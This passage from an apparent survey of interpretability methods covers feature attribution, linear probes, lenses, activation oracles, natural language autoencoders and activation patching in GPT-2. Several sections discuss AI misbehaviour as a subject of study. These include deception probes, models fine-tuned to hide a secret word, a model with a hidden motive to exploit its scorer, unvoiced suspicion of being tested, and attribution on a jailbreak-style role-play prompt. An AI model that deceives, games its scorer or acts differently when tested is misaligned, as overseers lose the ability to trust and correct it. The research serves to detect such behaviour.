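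Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the scores add up as completeness requires, and taking more steps if they don't. This check detects numerical error but not a bad baseline, because the scores add up for any baseline.

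The last row of the table uses a different baseline. It represents the absence of "short" with the word "long", which the invented classifier scores at −3.

| Method (invented numbers) | superb | brilliant | short | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, token deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, tokens deleted | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
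| Shapley values, "long" in place of "short" | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### Baselines, units, sums and broken text

None of these numbers is wrong, but a user who reads them as "importance" has accepted several assumptions.

One assumption is that the baseline is meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for an image classifier. For text they use an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word, because they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. That may be reasonable for a classifier, but a language model has no obviously neutral output, since it always predicts some next token. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that a feature that is relevant under one baseline can be irrelevant under another.

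Users also assume that tokens are the right units, but tokenisers split many words into fragments, and meaning often depends on whole phrases. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows a negative film review whose decisive words are "very little positive". Several methods marked "positive" or a neighbouring word but missed the full phrase, which reverses the meaning of "positive".

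Per-token scores also assume additivity. With one number per token, they cannot show that either of two words would be enough. A classifier in which each word of praise independently adds 2 would produce the same Shapley values as the invented classifier, even though deleting "superb" would lower the score by 2 points in the former and leave it unchanged in the latter. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result of this kind for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

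Finally, altering the text can itself affect the model's output. Deleting the second "John" from the running prompt leaves "When Mary and John went to the store, gave a drink to", whose main clause has no subject, and every later token moves one position earlier. If the logit difference falls, the cause may be the missing name or the broken sentence. Shapley methods run the model on arbitrary subsets of the input. Lundberg and Lee's approximation fills in the missing features as if they were independent of those present, but words in a sentence depend on each other. Some tools use a second language model to generate fluent replacements, but the score then depends on which replacements that model generates.

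### When the output is generated text

A classifier returns one number per class, but a language model that writes forty tokens makes forty predictions. Each prediction has its own score for every token before it, so the full result is a matrix. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that shows one column of this matrix at a time. In the paper's example, occlusion on a small Qwen3 model explains the output token "models". The highest score goes to "language", which the model wrote just before "models" and which isn't in the prompt. Text the model has already written can receive much of the attribution, which is awkward for a user who wants to know which part of the prompt mattered.

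The user also has to choose a target. It could be the logit of one token, the difference between two logits (as for "Mary" and "John"), or the log probability of the whole response:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ of the response. The sum gives one score per input token, but it counts a change in a routine word as much as an equal change in the word that carries the answer. The calculation holds the response fixed, so it measures how likely the model remains to write that response, not what it would write instead.

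The target can be text the model didn't generate. Wei and colleagues apply Token Highlighter, the gradient method in ICX360, to a role-play prompt that ends by asking how to cause physical harm. The target is an agreeable opening, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The request scores 0.190, and the two sentences of role-play before it score 0.152 and 0.136. These scores are lengths of gradient vectors, so they can't be negative. A high score shows that the model is sensitive to a sentence, but not whether the sentence made compliance more or less likely.

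When a model returns only text, without probabilities, MExGen uses the similarity between responses to compute LIME-style or Shapley-style scores for parts of the prompt. It starts with large parts, which reduces the number of model calls on long documents. CELL returns an edited prompt instead of scores. It replaces runs of consecutive words, by default with text from the language model BART, until the response differs in the chosen way. Anyone can check the result by running the edited prompt, but the result shows the effect of only that one edit.

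### What the libraries compute by default

Many of these choices are software defaults that users may not notice. In Interpreto, the user picks one of ten methods, but by default the library scores whole words, measures logits, and multiplies gradients by the input. A user who selects "Saliency", the usual name for the plain gradient, therefore gets the gradient multiplied by the input unless they turn that setting off. Poché and colleagues prefer logits because softmax makes each class's probability depend on all the others.

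Wei and colleagues write that Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch, handles generated text using the log probability of the entire output sequence, while the SHAP library treats generation as a series of classification problems and scores each input token for each output token. Scores also depend on whether the target is a logit or a log probability. A prompt word that raised every logit equally would get a positive score with logits and zero with log probabilities.

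Inseq, a library for generation models, scores input tokens with respect to the generated output. Huang and Chan used it with its default settings for every method except integrated gradients and ReAGent. Poché and colleagues list the library ferret as covering classification but not generation, so it computes scores with respect to a class. Neither their comparison nor the one by Wei and colleagues gives each library's default baseline, which readers would need to reproduce a score.

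### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the raw values, which they knew were on different scales.

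Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures and applied them to six methods. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two methods share, and rank agreement counts only shared features that also hold the same position. On a news classifier, with the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This figure can overstate the disagreement, because if one method inserts one extra word at the top and otherwise keeps the order, rank agreement drops to zero even though ten of the eleven words match. Feature agreement was higher, at 0.61 between the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. The classifier was an LSTM, a design older than the transformer, so these numbers don't carry over to current language models.

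In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement is uninformative. Two methods can contradict each other only if they share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of the output. Otherwise they compute different quantities, as occlusion and Shapley values do for "superb". This seems right, and it makes the problem easier to handle because a user can check the settings before looking for an error. But it doesn't help a user who has two rankings and doesn't know which quantity they need.

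### An impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of settings. Its theorem covers every method that is complete, in the sense above, and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

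Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how a model responds near a particular input, for example that it ignores a feature or that it reacts to it. Specificity is the chance of a correct decision when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. For any rule that uses only the attribution scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

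A coin flip already meets this limit, with a half for each. The proof constructs two models that differ near the input in the way the user wants to test, then adjusts their behaviour further away, towards the baseline, until their scores match. The pair of review classifiers with identical Shapley values is a similar but smaller example.

The theorem assumes a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models, such as neural networks, rich enough to include the constructed pair. It describes the worst case, and training might never produce models like that pair, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments, and simpler local methods did better on some of the tabular tasks. They ran no experiments on text, so the theorem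 is a reason for caution with language models, but the study doesn't show how often the methods fail on them.

The paper instead recommends defining the question and querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations. In the paper's example, testing whether a model with ten features is sensitive to small changes takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for the test to reach over 90% sensitivity. Some questions about prompts need far fewer. For example, one occlusion run is enough to find out whether the answer would change without a certain sentence.

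### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers usually compare methods by testing whether high-scoring tokens affect the model's output. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, gives a typical procedure. It ranks the tokens by the size of their scores and divides them into at most twenty groups. The deletion test removes the groups one at a time, highest first, and the insertion test starts from a fully altered input and restores them in the same order. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly in the deletion test and recover quickly in the insertion test. Both tests keep the generated tokens fixed.

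On the invented review, deleting tokens in the Shapley order gives outputs of 5, 5, 1 and 0, and the occlusion order gives 5, 4, 4 and 0. The Shapley order scores better overall because the area under its curve is smaller, but occlusion lowers the output more at the first step, so even in this small example, which method scores better depends on how many tokens the tester removes.

The tests also share a weakness with the methods they evaluate. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like the damaged input. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. For generated text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) finds that removal has a limited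 effect for every method tested, because models can write plausible text from memory when the evidence is gone.

Huang and Chan found another flaw in a newer pair of tests, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which blank out tokens at random with probabilities set by the scores. A method with higher average scores keeps more words and so looks better. With Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and reached 0.132 on Soft-NS, while integrated gradients kept about 18 and reached 0.089. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text, and repeated the comparison on Llama and Mistral-7B over five datasets.

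Random scores then came last on average for sufficiency, which measures whether the high-scoring words are enough to preserve the output. For comprehensiveness, which measures whether removing those words changes the output, some standard methods still averaged below random on each model. When methods beat random, it was mostly in tests that kept or removed more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the top words were in the wrong order or the models needed more context. They ran integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so this setting may partly explain its results.

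Other recent results are more favourable but harder to interpret. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which builds a graph on top of an existing attribution method. In sentence-level deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, CAGE won all 40 comparisons on two datasets and another 40 on mathematics problems. These tests, run by CAGE's own developers, show a consistent improvement over the underlying methods but don't show how faithful CAGE is. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models with four faithfulness measures, but uses only seven prompts.

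### Scores as hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this and reply that a score is a place to start looking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as "signals" for use alongside other debugging and validation. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry model and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They then inspected the architecture and found that it failed to combine information about atoms and bonds properly, a fault that exists whether or not the scores are valid. Another of their models, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which anyone can test by swapping the name.

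This defence is fair when someone runs a second test, but it doesn't cover uses in which the score is the last step. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The defence is generally weakest for low scores, because people investigate the tokens at the top of a list and ignore the rest. A user who followed up only the top occlusion score in the invented review would test "short" but not the praise.

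## Reading activations: what probes and vocabulary projection assume

An attribution score may mark the second "John" in the running prompt as important, but it doesn't show what the model has computed by that point. Methods that read activations try to recover this from the residual stream by turning a vector into a label, a list of likely next tokens or a passage of English. But a small classifier or second language model used for this step can supply part of the answer itself.

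### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies an activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and converts the result into probabilities over a set of labels:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(xA + b)$$

The researcher leaves the language model's weights alone and fits only $A$ and $b$, using labelled examples and minimising the average cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

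For the running prompt, $x$ might be the stream at the final "to" after layer 8, and $y$ might record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. With two labels, training finds one direction in the stream and a cut-off along it. The input can be sparse autoencoder features instead of the raw activation.

A linear probe only works if the property is linearly readable from the activation. Suppose two coordinates each take the value 1 or −1, and the property holds when they are equal. No straight line separates the two cases where it holds from the two where it doesn't, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four correctly. A low score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. A probe with a hidden layer would detect this property, but it can also learn properties that the activation doesn't represent in any useful sense.

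### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the task from its training labels. If "John" were the repeated name in every sentence with one label and never appeared in the others, a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the word "John".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech (45 possible tags) from the activations of ELMo, a language model older than GPT-2. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

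| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging is weak evidence about ELMo, even though the three probes look equally good on that task alone. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

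*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the random-tag control task because it gives "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best model for the control is therefore a pure memoriser, and the task hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a prompt reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper suggests that a representation may carry the information needed for random tags, which is plausible because a word's identity determines its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or complexity to get its score.

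Researchers still use such controls, and the better ones are designed around a specific shortcut in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

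### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Imagine that one coordinate of GPT-2 small's residual stream were 1 whenever the prompt mentioned a shop and 0 otherwise, and that every later matrix multiplied this coordinate by zero. A probe for shops would be right every time, but fixing the coordinate at 0 would affect the model's answer only very slightly, through normalisation.

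Hewitt and Liang's random tags are close to a real example of a probe finding information that the model doesn't use. The tags were invented after ELMo was trained, so ELMo can't have used them, but a linear probe still recovers 71.2% of them. Only an intervention can show whether a model uses what a probe finds.

### Probes as detectors

A probe that reliably fires when a model is deceiving someone can be a useful monitor even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. But the probe must also work on data unlike its training set, and recent results on this are mixed.

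*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five deception probes. On data like the training set, three of them reach an AUROC of 1.000. On two held-out datasets combined, AI Liar and Roleplaying, a logistic-regression probe that averages over tokens scores 0.722, and one that uses only the last token scores 0.571. Four of the five probes score above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the best score on Roleplaying is 0.706. In the training data and AI Liar, honest and deceptive examples have different system prompts but identical answers, while in Roleplaying the answers themselves differ. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, in which case they would be little use for detecting a model that lies without one.

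Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has a probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B that scores 0.964 on Roleplaying. The paper suggests that model size explains the difference, but one comparison can't establish that. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data instead. His probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but did badly when the data shifted. After training on varied writing styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles in models of 4 and 27 billion parameters. This is encouraging, though a new style is a milder change than a new kind of deception. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) says earlier work on strategic deception similarly found that probes do well in several settings but aren't robust enough to be the only defence.

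### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens avoids labels altogether. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to the stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l) = \text{Norm}(x^l)\,W_U$$

Since each layer adds to the residual stream, vocabulary projection shows the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. It assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the output layer, so that the direction that favours "Mary" at the end of the network also favours it in the middle.

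GPT-2 meets this assumption fairly well, which is one reason the logit lens gives such a readable curve on the running prompt. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that other models don't. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models.

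Their repair, the tuned lens, trains a matrix and a bias for each layer to translate its coordinates into those of the last:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^l) = \text{Norm}(x^l A_l + b_l)\,W_U$$

Training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. Because the target is the model's own output and not a human label, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't have. The lens could still predict "Mary" from some correlate that later layers ignore. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's activations. This tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, which is better evidence than an ordinary probe score that the model uses the same features as the lens.

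### Patchscopes

Both lenses return next-token probabilities, which are a poor way to express most of what a vector might contain. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) has the model describe the vector instead. The method saves a vector from one prompt, inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt, and lets the model continue the text. The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. The logit lens is the special case that inserts the vector at the last layer.

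In one example, the first prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the second lists a few subjects with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". When the first prompt's last-token vector from layer 1 or 2 replaces the placeholder's vector, Vicuna 13B describes a country in the United Kingdom. With the vector from layer 4 or 5, it describes a royal title, and with the one from layer 6, it names Diana, gives her dates and calls her the first wife of Prince Charles. The model seems to assemble the phrase gradually, but the layers after the insertion can add knowledge, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, so the dates may not have been in the vector.

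The Patchscopes paper also compares its method with a logistic-regression probe on twelve tasks, and Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six. For naming a company's chief executive, Patchscopes averaged 47.8% accuracy and the probe 5.0%. The comparison favored Patchscopes, because half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe, and a Patchscope counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one insertion layer.

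### Models that describe activations

A Patchscope requires a model to interpret a vector in a position where it has never received one. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced, trains a model to interpret such vectors. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a proprietary language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as a persona, along with a question and answer about that attribute. The researcher saves the target's activations on the prompt and fine-tunes another model to answer the question from those activations.

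Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They added yes/no classification questions and the task of predicting text just before or after the activation. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. At each placeholder token, the software adds the target's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own stream $h_i$, rescaled to the same length:

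$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

A user can then ask anything in plain English. One test used copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method with access to the model's internals. It tends to answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

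Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation $h$ in text $z$ and another to rebuild the activation from the text alone, giving $\hat{h}(z)$. They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

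where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic has used the method in audits before releasing its models. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions kept suggesting that the user's first language was Russian. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Nobody had to think of asking about Russian, which is the main advantage over an oracle.

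### Checking the descriptions

The reconstruction score doesn't require the text to be true, and a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system whose descriptions identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classify the same activations better.

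Claims about the input are the easiest to check, since the auditor has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and longer training did not reduce it. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved accuracy by adding a short final phase of training that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

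Even when a describer makes correct claims about the input, it may be reconstructing the nearby text and commenting on that, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for it by taking activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checking whether the answers change. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the user's message the same and applies existing autoencoders to copies of four models, each fine-tuned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions name the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. Since the message is the same each time, its text can't explain why the descriptions name different words.

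The most direct check is to intervene. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the residual stream. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

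Claims that a model privately suspects it is being tested are harder to check. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts yielded descriptions of this suspicion, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced it. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test, and stayed level or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. These results support comparing the rate between conditions, but not treating it as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

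Bazzani and Mossing built tests with known answers. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate at identifying a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the activations for this. Every score rose in the first 100 steps of training. Two then fell while reconstruction kept improving, which is good evidence that descriptions can improve on the training objective without becoming more useful to an auditor.

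### What the software leaves to the user

Most methods for reading activations need little software. For a probe, a hook saves the activations, and any general machine-learning library can fit a logistic regression to them. The logit lens reuses two operations from the model's own code. A tuned lens has to be trained, but Belrose and colleagues found that one trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 13B.

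Activation-to-text models are the exception because they depend on weights trained for a particular target model. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released training code and autoencoders for several open models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that an autoencoder can also be used on lightly fine-tuned copies of its target, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

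Users have to choose which layer to read, since no library can do it for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model whose hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed this motive, while those trained on layers two-thirds of the way through revealed only particular habits that followed from it. Some researchers use more than one layer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) queries an oracle at three depths, and also swaps the order of the two possible answers in case the order matters. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives its oracle activations from every layer at once.

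The best token position to read depends on what the user is looking for. In Bazzani and Mossing's secret-word test, the word appeared mostly in descriptions from the start of the model's reply, and averaging activations over more tokens made it harder to recover. When the model invented a fact, the signal ran through the whole invented passage, so averaging helped until the window extended beyond it.

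The data split is the easiest choice to get wrong, because a bad split produces excellent scores. If a script generates thousands of sentences about Mary and John and splits them at random, the same names and templates appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting by topic may not be enough. In *Rift* (2026), lie detectors trained on one subject (geography, science or history) score a perfect 1.000 on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would train on one format of lie and test on another.

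## Changing activations to find causes: what patching, steering and circuit discovery assume

Changing a model's activations during a run can show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. But the change puts the model into a state that no prompt produced, so the result depends on which activations the experimenter replaces, what replaces them and which prompts supply the replacements.

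### One patched activation

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) distinguish the clean prompt, which is the original, from the corrupted prompt, in which "Mary" replaces the second "John". Activation patching copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. Its normalised effect is the share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs that the patch closes.

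In the TransformerLens demo, the average difference is 3.55 for the clean case and −3.55 for the corrupted case. Suppose restoring one head's output raised the difference to 1.42 (an invented figure). The effect would be (1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.70, meaning that restoring the head's output would recover 70% of the gap.

The experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one destroys the answer.

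Reading 0.70 as the head's importance takes four things for granted:

- The patched run stays close to states that the model normally meets.
- A whole attention head is a sensible unit, and doesn't mix several unrelated jobs.
- No other component changes its behaviour to make up for the patch.
- The chosen pairs of prompts represent the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

### What to put in the gap

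Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". On a "Mary" prompt, zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 5 (the average over both kinds of prompt), and resample ablation replaces it with 4, the value from a "John" prompt. When the replacement value comes from a chosen second prompt, resample ablation is also called activation patching.

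Mean and resample ablation remove what varies between the prompts and keep what they share. Here the head always writes at least 4, and later layers may rely on that constant. Zero ablation also removes the constant, which may be why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, and the resulting errors spread through the network.

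### The circuit for the running prompt

Patching a head's output affects everything downstream of it. To trace how information passes between heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along selected routes. They first patched each head's direct contribution to the logits at the final "to", holding the outputs of other attention heads fixed. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and worked back towards the input.

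| Head type | Active at | Attends mainly to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Copies information about "John" one place forward |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
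| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name into the output |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Pushes against the name |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support these descriptions. When Wang and colleagues passed the vector for a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that altering the position information sent by the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position reduced it by less than 8% as much as patching those heads.

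To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues applied mean ablation to every head and token position outside it. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averages over the ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. They computed a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammar at each position the same. They did not ablate the feed-forward blocks, although the model fails the task without those after the first layer. The circuit and its 87% faithfulness score therefore cover only the attention heads' part of the computation.

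They also asked whether the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ still match after both lose the same set of heads $K$. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the gap is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The gap was small when $K$ was chosen at random or consisted of one type of head. A search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. The faithfulness score did not reveal this. The smaller circuit, which lacks the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit.

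The backup heads are the clearest evidence against the assumption that other components don't compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over the copying, some of which had behaved quite differently beforehand. A small effect from an ablation therefore doesn't show that the component was inactive. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

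### How far the settings decide the result

Zhang and Nanda reran the search for this circuit on 500 prompts, patching one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding, and they found different sets of heads with the two methods. When they used noise and measured effects by probability, head 0.10 also appeared harmful, although this duplicate token head helps with the task.

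Noise seems to do more than remove information. On average, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" in clean prompts, but with noise they split it between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a name swap (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is consistent with the concern that noise takes the model outside its normal range. The problem also affects an influential claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a band of early-to-middle feed-forward layers. The peak on which that claim rests was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

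The choice of measure also affects which heads patching detects. After the name swap, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 pushes against the right name, but its effect on the probability was −0.022, short of the cut-off of about −0.027. The head was detected using the logit difference, which has no such floor. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference and choosing replacement words that keep the prompt natural.

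Even with those settings, corrupting the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, almost every technique found all three. Corrupting different words traces different information through the model, so a single pair of prompts can give a result that looks clean but is incomplete.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how finished circuits are tested. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They varied those choices for the Wang circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the faithfulness score, and doing so at specific token positions raised the median well above 100%. Scores were lower when ablated activations were replaced with resampled values rather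 than averages, and when ablation covered every token position rather than specific ones.

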